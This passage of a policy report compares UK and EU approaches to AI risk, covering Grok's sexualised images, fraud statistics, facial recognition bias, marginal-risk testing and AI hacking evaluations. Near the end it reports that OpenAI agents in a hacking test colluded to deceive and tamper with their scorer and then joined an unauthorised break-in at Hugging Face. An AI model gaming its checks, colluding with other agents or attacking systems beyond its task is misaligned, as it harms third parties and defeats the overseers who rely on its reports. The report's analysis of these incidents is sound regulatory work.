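A law that lists high-risk uses will omit some that turn out to matter. The Act lists AI that prices life and health insurance as high-risk, but not AI that prices car insurance. *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism* (Gikay, 2024) centres its comparison of the EU and Britain on this problem. Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University London, argues that the Act's fixed categories regulate some harmless systems too heavily and miss some harmful ones. Gikay thinks the EU chose these categories largely to stay consistent with its product safety laws, which sort goods in a similar way.

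Gikay prefers Britain's incremental approach, in which regulators add rules as they learn about particular uses. But he wants Britain to improve it by adopting a general principle for classifying risk, so that each regulator could judge a system in its context. He thinks regulators should also consider how often the feared harm occurs, because technical or organisational safeguards may make it rare. He expects this approach to cost companies less, although British firms that sell AI in the EU will still have to follow the Act.

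The Act is more flexible than this criticism implies. A developer can show that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow clerical task, unless the system profiles people. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas without a new law, and must review the list every year. It might add car insurance this way if it considered such insurance an essential service. Adding a use outside the eight areas requires new legislation.

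Experience supports both sides. Legislators added the ban on intimate images within about eight months of the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus, which is quick for the EU. But they had to rethink the original proposal for the Act when ChatGPT showed that classifying AI by use left out general-purpose models. Britain's record since Gikay wrote is also discouraging, because ministers never completed the search for gaps that their version of incrementalism relied on.

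### Models that improve after training

The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations has a similar weakness, because it ignores the gains that Bengio and colleagues describe from using more computing power when a model answers. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one. A model below the threshold might therefore match one above it.

The Act's preamble counts the computing power used before release for initial training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, but not the computing power the model uses when it answers. Under Commission guidelines, a firm that retrains another firm's model generally counts as a developer only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

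The stronger reply is that the threshold creates only a presumption, while the legal test is capability. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It can consider the model's test results, size, training data and number of individual and business users. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation.

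The Act can therefore cover these models, but only if the Commission notices them. Developers must notify the Commission of models above the threshold, but officials have to discover for themselves that a model below it is unusually capable, perhaps after its release, and then justify the designation. A test based on capability would avoid this problem but would be harder to apply before training ends, when a developer knows the size of the training run but not what the model will be able to do.

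### Fines without compensation

The Act's duties aim to prevent harm, and its penalties do not compensate anybody. Fines that the AI Office imposes go into the EU budget. Kretschmer and colleagues wanted liability to be the main tool instead. If a system broke the law, its developer would have to know what data had gone into it and how to retrain it. They would divide liability between developer and deployer partly by whether the problem came from changes in the outside world or from deliberate manipulation of the data.

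They also doubted that the Commission's draft could work as written. The draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is impossible for most real data. It also relied on human oversight, although people react too slowly and see too few of a system's outputs to catch rare mistakes. Legislators later kept human oversight but softened the data requirement, which now applies to the best extent possible and in view of the system's purpose.

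Relying on liability alone leaves the same problem of proof that led the Commission to propose the Act, but the documents the Act requires could provide the evidence. Prevention and compensation therefore depend on each other, and in 2021 the Commission planned both, leaving liability for AI to separate rules. In 2022 it proposed a directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

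The EU did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This should help people injured by faulty medical systems. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it will not help a job applicant rejected by biased software. Once the high-risk rules apply, that applicant will be able to complain to the authorities and demand an explanation from the employer, but will still have to seek compensation under data protection law or national equality law.

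## Whether existing law can control old harms at a larger scale

Suppose an authority can investigate 500 cases of some offence a year and fines the offender £10,000 in each. If people commit the offence 1,000 times a year, each offence has a 50 per cent chance of being investigated, and the expected fine is £5,000. Then an AI tool makes the offence so easy that people commit it 20,000 times a year. Under the same law, the chance of investigation falls to 2.5 per cent and the expected fine to £250. Someone who stood to gain £1,000 from the offence had good reason to hold back before the tool existed and has little reason now.

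The two sides of the AI regulation debate first disagree about cases like this. People who would leave AI to existing law can argue that the offence, the penalty and the authority are all still in place, while their opponents can reply that the authority no longer deters anybody.

The expected fine is the number of investigations divided by the number of offences, multiplied by the fine. A government that wants to restore it to £5,000 can pay for more investigations, raise the fine or reduce the number of offences.

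| | Offences | Investigations | Fine | Chance of investigation | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 1,000 | 500 | £10,000 | 50% | £5,000 |
| After the tool | 20,000 | 500 | £10,000 | 2.5% | £250 |
| With more investigations | 20,000 | 10,000 | £10,000 | 50% | £5,000 |
| With a bigger fine | 20,000 | 500 | £200,000 | 2.5% | £5,000 |
| With most offences prevented | 1,000 | 500 | £10,000 | 50% | £5,000 |

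Few authorities could expect to get twenty times as many investigators, and a fine of £200,000 deters only people who could pay it. Prevention costs the authority least, but someone else has to do it, usually the firm whose service the offenders use. The example assumes that every offence needs its own investigation. If all 20,000 offences pass through one company, investigating that company once may be enough.

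### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's company, which also owned the social network X in January 2026. Users could ask Grok's public account on X to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They put 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of all the images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed about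 65 per cent of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which implies just over three million sexualised images in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000.

These figures are not counts of crimes. The campaign group included people in swimwear and, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, did not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures that Grok had invented from a written description. The share also depends on the definition. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of a separate sample of over 20,000 showed people in minimal clothing.

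These doubts hardly affect the conclusion about scale because the numbers are so large. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Even if only one in forty of the 1.8 million images was unlawful, Grok posted more unlawful images in nine days than the forum had videos at its peak. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work to make than a picture, but the effort required is part of what AI changed.

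British law already covered much of this conduct. It was a crime to possess a sexual image of a child, even an artificial one, or to share an intimate image of an adult without consent. On 6 February it also became a crime to create such an image or ask somebody to create it. But police who pursued the users one by one would have faced the problem in the invented example on a much larger scale.

X could act on all the requests at once. On 8 January it limited image generation on its platform to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later it barred users from asking Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Neither change applied to Grok's own app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

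Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to take proportionate measures to keep illegal intimate images away from their users. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) said investigations typically take months because its staff must gather evidence through binding requests, give the company a full hearing and issue a provisional decision before a final one. Ofcom also planned to test X and Grok from its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

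In October Ofcom set aside the duties to protect children and narrowed its case against X to illegal content. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), explains that it did so because X had fixed a flaw that let some unverified accounts reach pornography, after investigators raised it. Ofcom has made no finding on child protection or illegal content, and in early December the case was still open with no provisional decision. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

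The threat of enforcement may have done some good before any decision. X introduced its first restriction three days after Ofcom contacted it, though other governments were also asking questions. But Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Consent is often hard for a company to check, but in those tests Grok had been told there was none.

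### How much fraud involves AI

It is harder to prove that AI has increased the scale of fraud, because most organisations that count fraud do not record whether the criminal used AI. The fullest British figures are in the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for banks and other financial firms. Criminals stole £1.28 billion in 2025, 4 per cent more than in 2024, and the number of cases rose 11 per cent to 4.06 million. Losses rose fastest where criminals tricked people into sending the money themselves, by 19 per cent to £576.4 million.

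Yet losses fell in the scams where a cloned voice would seem most useful. Criminals who posed as bank staff or police officers took £55.5 million, and those who posed as other trusted people or organisations took £36.9 million, both the lowest totals since 2020. Losses to investment scams rose by 40 per cent to a record £221.5 million, and losses to romance scams also reached a record. AI could be helping with those, for example by writing months of affectionate messages, but the British data don't show whether it is. Many of the investment and romance scams reported in 2025 probably began some time earlier, because victims can be slow to realise they have been cheated.

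The FBI does record AI, and its method explains much of the uncertainty about the $893 million in AI-related losses it reported for 2025. It attaches AI to a complaint as a separate label, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million*, so the same case can count as both AI-related and an investment scam. The total comes from complaints that referenced AI, as iTnews describes, so it reflects what victims noticed and mentioned. The FBI acknowledges that this can leave cases out. It could also overstate AI's role, if a victim mistakes a convincing human impostor for AI or falls for a fake investment in an AI company.

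HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI recorded about 453,000 complaints of online fraud, with losses of $17.7 billion. Even if every AI-related complaint concerned fraud, they would account for only about 5 per cent of both the complaints and the losses.

No reliable figure exists for losses to AI impersonation alone. AI-related losses outside investment scams came to roughly $261 million. That is small compared with the totals that the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, lists for impersonation with or without AI, which include $797.9 million lost to people posing as government officials and $3 billion lost to business email compromise, in which criminals often pose as a colleague or supplier. But some investment scams use faked videos of celebrities, so losses to AI impersonation could be higher than $261 million.

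Scam attempts may be rising much faster than successful scams. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, recorded 62 per cent more attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. UK Finance, which counts only successful scams, recorded 7 per cent more cases in which victims sent the money themselves. The data cover different firms, and BioCatch has a commercial interest in the threat, but the gap is what one would expect if banks were stopping most of the extra attempts.

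Criminal justice explains little of that. A specialist police unit funded by the banks has secured 1,110 convictions since 2004, while banks confirmed more than four million cases of fraud in 2025. Other forces also catch fraudsters, and one gang can be behind thousands of cases, so the chance of being caught is higher than those figures suggest. Still, no realistic increase in detectives could keep up with the caseload. Banks prevented far more fraud, stopping 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without the customer's authorisation.

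In October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator also gave banks a stronger reason to stop customers from being tricked into paying fraudsters, by requiring banks to reimburse most victims up to £85,000. In the first year, victims recovered 88 per cent of the losses that the rules covered. The rules place a new duty on firms that did not commit the fraud, but they apply whatever tool the criminal used, so a victim does not have to show whether the caller's voice was real.

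UK Finance wants technology and telephone companies to bear similar responsibility to banks. By its figures, 66 per cent of these frauds begin online and another 17 per cent by telephone or text, while only the financial sector has to repay victims. Banks would benefit from sharing the bill, and the online cases account for only 32 per cent of the money lost. But a social network loses little when a scam advert it carries succeeds, and it can remove the advert for everybody.

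### Faces that the software gets wrong

Fraud victims usually discover that their money has gone, but people whom software treats unfairly may never learn why, and so may never complain. Dr Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), gave two examples to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026.

A Home Office report in November 2025 found that the algorithm used to search for faces in the police national database matched the wrong person more often for black people and for women. The false positive rate was highest for black women, at up to 9.9 per cent. Because that figure is a maximum, it does not show how often police searches go wrong in practice. Even so, the errors matter more than one officer's bad memory for faces, because the software repeats them for everyone who uses it.

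Stephenson's other example was an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. He struggled to find any way to resolve the problem except going to court, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's support. Equality law covered him, but a regulator that helps one driver at a time will reach few of the people the same software locks out, unless the case also leads the company to correct the software.

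Scale makes such errors easier to find as well as more harmful. Nobody can test every manager for prejudice, but a tester can run thousands of faces through one algorithm and compare the results. The Home Office did this for a system that police were already using, although testing could have found the errors before it went live. Testing will not settle every complaint. Stephenson also pointed out that London's police have used live facial recognition more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations. Better software would not change where police decide to put cameras.

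Stephenson gave the committee a third example, which is much weaker evidence about AI. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had tried to find people who were still claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 per cent of the cases, the claimants had not permanently left. She presented this as a use of AI, but the fault she described was in the travel data. The records missed some people who had come home through the Republic of Ireland and across the land border, and others had never taken their flight.

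A clerk comparing the same records by hand would have made the same mistakes, and Stephenson's account does not show that HMRC used anything more advanced than automatic matching. The case is still relevant to the question of scale, because a computer can apply a bad assumption to thousands of families in an afternoon. But it does not support a law aimed specifically at AI, because such a law might not have covered it.

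### What the regulators asked for

The three regulators who gave evidence at that hearing mostly thought their powers were adequate. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office said that it could intervene where organisations failed on accountability or openness, and would soon be able to demand technical reports and compel witnesses. Stephenson said that on discrimination the EHRC lacked capacity more than powers. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom was confident that large fines would work on the biggest technology companies, though he said Ofcom had not yet tested its power to seek court orders cutting off services.

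Malcolm also admitted that the right to have personal data deleted is hard to apply to a model that cannot delete it. He warned that collecting less data, which privacy law encourages, can make a system more biased. Breeze said that some image generators, like some chatbots, were not clearly covered by the Online Safety Act.

The EHRC complained mainly about its funding. In 2012 the government set its budget at £17.1 million, which was then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal functions, and froze it there. Stephenson said this amounted to a 35 per cent cut, while the commission had taken on extra work such as reporting on the gender pay gap. Ministers had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before the spending review, but she said they never did so with the EHRC. If the authority in the invented example lost 35 per cent of its investigations, the chance of an investigation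 would fall from 2.5 to about 1.6 per cent.

Ofcom is much better equipped, with around 100 technology experts and 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, but it estimates it regulates about 150,000 services. Breeze said Ofcom's greatest challenge was the speed of change. Computer Weekly concluded from the session that much enforcement is reactive because regulators lack capacity.

### More money or prevention at source

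The hearing is good evidence for funding regulators first. The EHRC can already demand the data behind a system it suspects of discrimination, and a new statute would help little if the commission could not afford to enforce it. Extra money would also pay for joint work with other regulators, which Stephenson asked for, and for more cases like the driver's.

But money alone cannot keep up with a twentyfold rise in offences, and Ofcom's later evidence also casts doubt on whether fines work. In a letter to a House of Lords committee on 6 October, Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, reported that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2 per cent of the total. Most of the 11 were small and based overseas, and some had arranged their affairs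 to avoid enforcement. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay.

So the opening example overstates the expected fine, because it assumes that the authority collects fines in full. Raising the fine to £200,000 makes no difference to an offender who can ignore it.

Prevention at source works best when many offences depend on a few firms that an authority can find, such as X, the banks and the supplier of a police algorithm. It is harder to use against a fraudster running a downloaded model at home, or a small website in a country whose courts will not recognise a British judgment. In those cases, the practical place to act may be the payment company or internet provider that connects them to their victims.

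Preventing harm this way does not always require an AI statute. The Online Safety Act already makes platforms guard against illegal content. Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. The reimbursement rules for banks do not mention AI either. The EU's new ban on tools that make intimate images without consent applies earlier, to the company that sells the generator, and would reach images that users make in private and never post. For Grok, the ban is the more complete answer, since X's restrictions did not cover the Grok app and website.

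Preventive duties also have drawbacks. A bank that delays suspicious payments will delay some honest ones, and an image generator that refuses to edit photographs of real people will refuse harmless requests. A small firm may find testing expensive. These drawbacks are easier to justify for sexual images than for software whose errors a court or regulator can correct. A harmful request for a sexual image is often obvious, and a victim cannot withdraw a picture once it has spread.

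On this evidence, tackling discrimination requires money first, along with a rule that systems be tested before public bodies use them. Tackling fraud requires giving online platforms some of the responsibility that banks already carry. The case for changing the law is strongest for sexual deepfakes, and Ofcom has proposed some of the changes. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom seek court orders against a company solely because it has not paid a fine. Griffiths also suggested making interim orders easier to obtain, since they now require almost as much evidence as full orders.

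He also suggested letting Ofcom order companies to act immediately in urgent cases without going to court, subject to safeguards. Grok posted its 4.4 million images in nine days, and Ofcom opened its formal investigation four days later.

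## How to test whether a risk is new

People faked sexual images with photo-editing software long before Grok existed. To work out how much AI added to the harm in January 2026, researchers have to estimate how much of it the same people would have done with the tools they already had. They call the difference *marginal risk*, which is the chance of a harm when people can use an AI system minus the chance when they can use only the next-best tools.

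People who want to rely on existing law tend to think AI adds little to the risk of most harms, because a criminal can already search the web, buy hacking software or hire an expert. People who want new statutes think it adds a lot to the risk of a few very serious harms.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the test its usual form. Narayanan was one of the 25 authors. They were writing about open-weight models and wanted to know what risk these add to the risk from closed models or older technology such as web search. Several of them had already proposed the idea in a policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University. They borrowed the method from computer security, where analysts describe a threat in detail before deciding how to defend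 against it. They ask anyone who claims that a model is dangerous to

- say who the attacker is and how the attack would work;
- estimate how much of the harm happens already;
- describe the existing defences;
- give evidence that the model adds to the harm;
- consider how hard it would be to defend against the added part;
- state their assumptions and what they do not know.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They also tried the method on two kinds of misuse. They judged that open models added little risk when attackers used them to search for software flaws, because attackers and defenders had both used automated tools for that purpose for years. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images, because a user can adapt an open model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone or laptop.

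### One model and two baselines

The test's result depends on which tool counts as the next best. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody carries out a certain kind of attack using search engines and textbooks. A company builds a model that would raise the chance to 3 per cent, but an older model that anybody can download free has already raised it to 2.8 per cent.

| Baseline | Chance without the new model | Chance with it | Marginal risk |
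|---|---|---|---|
| Tools from before AI | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| The older free model | 2.8% | 3% | 0.2 points |

Both results are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. The company deciding whether to hold back this one model should use the 0.2 points, because nobody can recall the older model. A parliament deciding whether such models need rules at all should use the 2 points, which is what AI as a whole has added.

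A regulator who always used the most recent free model as the baseline could approve a long series of releases without ever seeing a large increase in risk. Ten models that each added 0.2 percentage points would raise the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to 3 per cent.

The baseline is already changing quickly. In tests of hacking ability in 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones. It has since measured a smaller gap, but cautions that this does not show whether open models will match the largest recent advances.

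A small marginal risk can still matter if the harm is very large. If the attack would kill 100,000 people, an increase of 0.2 percentage points in its probability amounts to 200 expected deaths a year. Marginal risk can also be negative, because defenders can use the new model too. If hospitals and network operators used it to repair their systems and the chance of an attack fell to 0.8 per cent, the model would have made people safer than they were before AI.

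### "Net new" risks and public information

A version of the test appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on abilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

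OpenAI defines an outcome as net new if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and without frontier AI. Its example of a baseline is the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. An outcome also counts as net new if people could not previously have achieved it at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker. A harm that is new only in scale can therefore meet OpenAI's criterion, although it is an amplified risk by this report's definitions.

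OpenAI uses something close to the distinction between amplified and novel risks to decide when its safeguards must be in place. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. It reaches "Critical" if it presents a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

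A 2021 baseline would give the larger figure in the invented example. It also stays fixed when a rival releases something dangerous, so the release does not affect whether a risk counts as new. However, the framework's section on marginal risk allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous abilities and weaker protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

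The framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI still applied the framework's definition of the Critical level for hacking when assessing a forthcoming model called Astra, after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026.

California legislators chose a similar baseline in SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers that also imposes wider duties. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the model must have done one of three things:

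- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that the public can get in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (another name for a general-purpose model). A developer can therefore excuse its model by pointing to a textbook but not to a rival's model. This again makes the marginal risk 2 points in the invented example.

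The words "substantially similar form" leave room for argument. Everything a model tells a beginner might be in a university library, but the model can also collect the material, put it in order and explain why the beginner's last attempt failed. The developer's lawyer would stress that each fact was public, while a prosecutor would argue that no public source combined them in this way.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists two other exclusions, one for lawful activity by the federal government and one for harm that a model caused in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. The second is also a kind of marginal test, since it depends on whether the model made a difference.

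### Trials of help with biological weapons

Researchers can measure marginal risk more directly in biology than in most fields. In an *uplift trial*, they give one group access to the internet and another group access to the internet and an AI model, set both the same tasks and compare the results. A trial without the first group would show only that a model can provide dangerous information. Gopal and colleagues found in 2023, for example, that open models could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic, but Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the same information was on the internet.

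Two trials of this kind came out in early 2024, one by Mouton and colleagues and the other by Patwardhan and colleagues. Neither found that a language model gave people significantly more of the information needed for a biological attack than the internet did. Kapoor and colleagues, who cite both trials, add that information may not be the main obstacle, because an attacker also has to make and use the weapon.

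The research group Active Site tested the practical part in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with or without AI models. Together, the tasks resembled the steps in building a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the core steps. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Combining the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

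These results don't support the claim that the models of the time turned novices into weapon-makers, but they can't rule out a substantial effect either, because so few people in either group succeeded. With the invented percentages, researchers would need about 760 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 3 per cent, by the usual statistical standard. They would need about 110,000 in each group to detect a rise from 2.8 to 3 per cent. A regulator who insisted on the older free model as the baseline would therefore be requiring a trial too large for any laboratory to run.

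The trials also go out of date quickly. Active Site tested models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because of uncertainty, not a measured effect. OpenAI's threshold makes the same kind of comparison as the trials. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating *known* threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

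This risk is mainly new in scale, but it would also be new in cause if a model could carry out the whole process without a person, a capability OpenAI counts as Critical. The trials provide little evidence of whether a model could do this, because they measure how well people do the work.

### The AI Security Institute's network tests

The evidence on hacking is more recent and much less ambiguous. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network that followed many of the practices security experts recommend. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for a model to find.

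AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the detailed results.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
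|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Besides running familiar hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier networks. The change also came quickly. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulated a small, weakly defended network. According to AISI, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

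The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In another test, the security company Irregular set GPT-6 Astra problems on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

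To estimate the marginal risk from AISI's result, one would need to know how often a skilled human team could break into Zero Energy, and at what cost. States and organised criminals already have such teams. But $168 would not pay a security professional for a day, so the model would most help attackers who could never have hired one. Under OpenAI's definition, a familiar attack can be net new if it costs much less or a less capable attacker can carry it out. OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for hacking, and AISI said its results supported that rating.

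Criminals' use of AI looks much more familiar. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC reported in November that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Many attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that basic security measures would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but also easier to detect. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks more than the attackers' goals.

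The attacks the NCSC describes are new in scale. The Zero Energy result suggests a new cause as well, since a person would only have to set the goal and the model would find a way in that nobody had planned. But it would still be clear whom to prosecute, so on present evidence AI hacking at a criminal's request is an amplified risk, though a severe one.

A judgement of marginal risk can go out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. They said this rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, now expects AI to favour attackers because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. Because Kapoor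 and colleagues wrote down their assumptions, it is easy to see which part of their analysis needs redoing.

### Harm that nobody wanted

The 1 per cent baseline in the invented example comes from people who would attempt the attack with whatever tools they had. Kapoor and colleagues designed their method for such deliberate misuse. They set aside the possibility of AI systems taking control and acknowledged that the method does not cover "unknown unknowns", or risks that nobody yet understands.

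In July 2026 OpenAI's agents caused a harm that nobody had asked for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened between 7 and 13 July. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

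OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant each agent to work alone on its own task. Some of the tasks were impossible, though neither OpenAI nor the test's designers intended this. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents eventually used the service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

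Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answers to their tasks. They believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, though METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check. So they organised large joint projects to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

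About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of these projects. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Their recorded reasoning shows that agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

METR's account is good evidence of what the agents did, but it has limits. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. Some of the relevant activity was missing from the data. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment for the work but did accept free use of OpenAI's models.

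Marginal risk is of little help with this case. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face, so without the agents the chance that OpenAI's evaluation team would have done so by other means was practically zero. Subtracting that chance from the risk with the agents leaves almost the whole risk. Critics of new AI laws therefore cannot argue that the harm would have happened anyway, but the calculation doesn't help supporters show how large the risk is either.

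Some unintended harms have a natural baseline. If a self-driving car replaces a human driver, researchers can compare the two crash rates, and they can compare a diagnostic tool's mistakes with a doctor's. These comparisons work because the system has taken over a job that people did before. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not replacing people whose job was to attack it, so their attack has no such baseline.

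Under OpenAI's definition, harm that arises from an AI system's own conduct is almost automatically net new, because nobody could bring it about without frontier AI. But in 2025 OpenAI put several such risks, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist being shut down, on a secondary list for further research, partly because it did not yet think the threat was well enough understood. California's test applies a comparison with other sources only when a model supplies information, so a model that evades its developer's control can count as a catastrophic risk regardless of what information is publicly available.

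For unintended harm, comparing the same system with and without a precaution is more useful. Suppose agents have a 4 per cent chance of breaking out of a poorly isolated test and a 1 per cent chance of breaking out of a well isolated one. Better isolation would then remove 3 percentage points of risk. METR's findings suggest which precautions to examine in OpenAI's case, such as checking that tasks are possible and making sure that agents cannot reach one another. Courts make a similar comparison in negligence cases when they consider what a careful defendant would have done.

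Researchers do not yet have reliable figures of this kind. They do know the incident was not unique. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. AISI's count of unauthorised actions in its July tests is a start, but it covers only a few days at one institute.

The Hugging Face attack did not have a new kind of outcome, because breaking into computers is an old crime. It was also not a loss of control in the extreme sense, because the agents were still running on OpenAI's systems and the activity declined when many of their runs ended. METR does not know why so many runs ended early on 12 July, so the decline is not evidence that somebody stopped the agents.

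The attack was new in cause, because no person chose the target or wanted the result. It was also new in position, because the harm came before there was any product, customer or deployer other than the developer. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The number of agents working together may make the attack new in scale too, although a human group could have carried out a break-in of this kind. Whether the risk was novel or amplified depends on whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible for what its agents did.

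## Risks that neither system covers well

Nobody has yet settled whether British or EU law could hold OpenAI responsible for its agents' attack on Hugging Face. This is an example of a *regulatory gap*, a harm that no regulator has both the legal remit and the practical power to address. Some gaps open because AI does something that lawmakers did not anticipate. Others exist because lawmakers defined an authority's job around older products, or never created an authority for that field. Legislatures can close the second kind more easily, often with a short amendment.

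Five cases show how the British and EU systems handle AI risks: a tool that ranks job applicants, a companion chatbot, an AI agent that causes harm before its release, an open-weight model published abroad, and harms that build up slowly or break no law.

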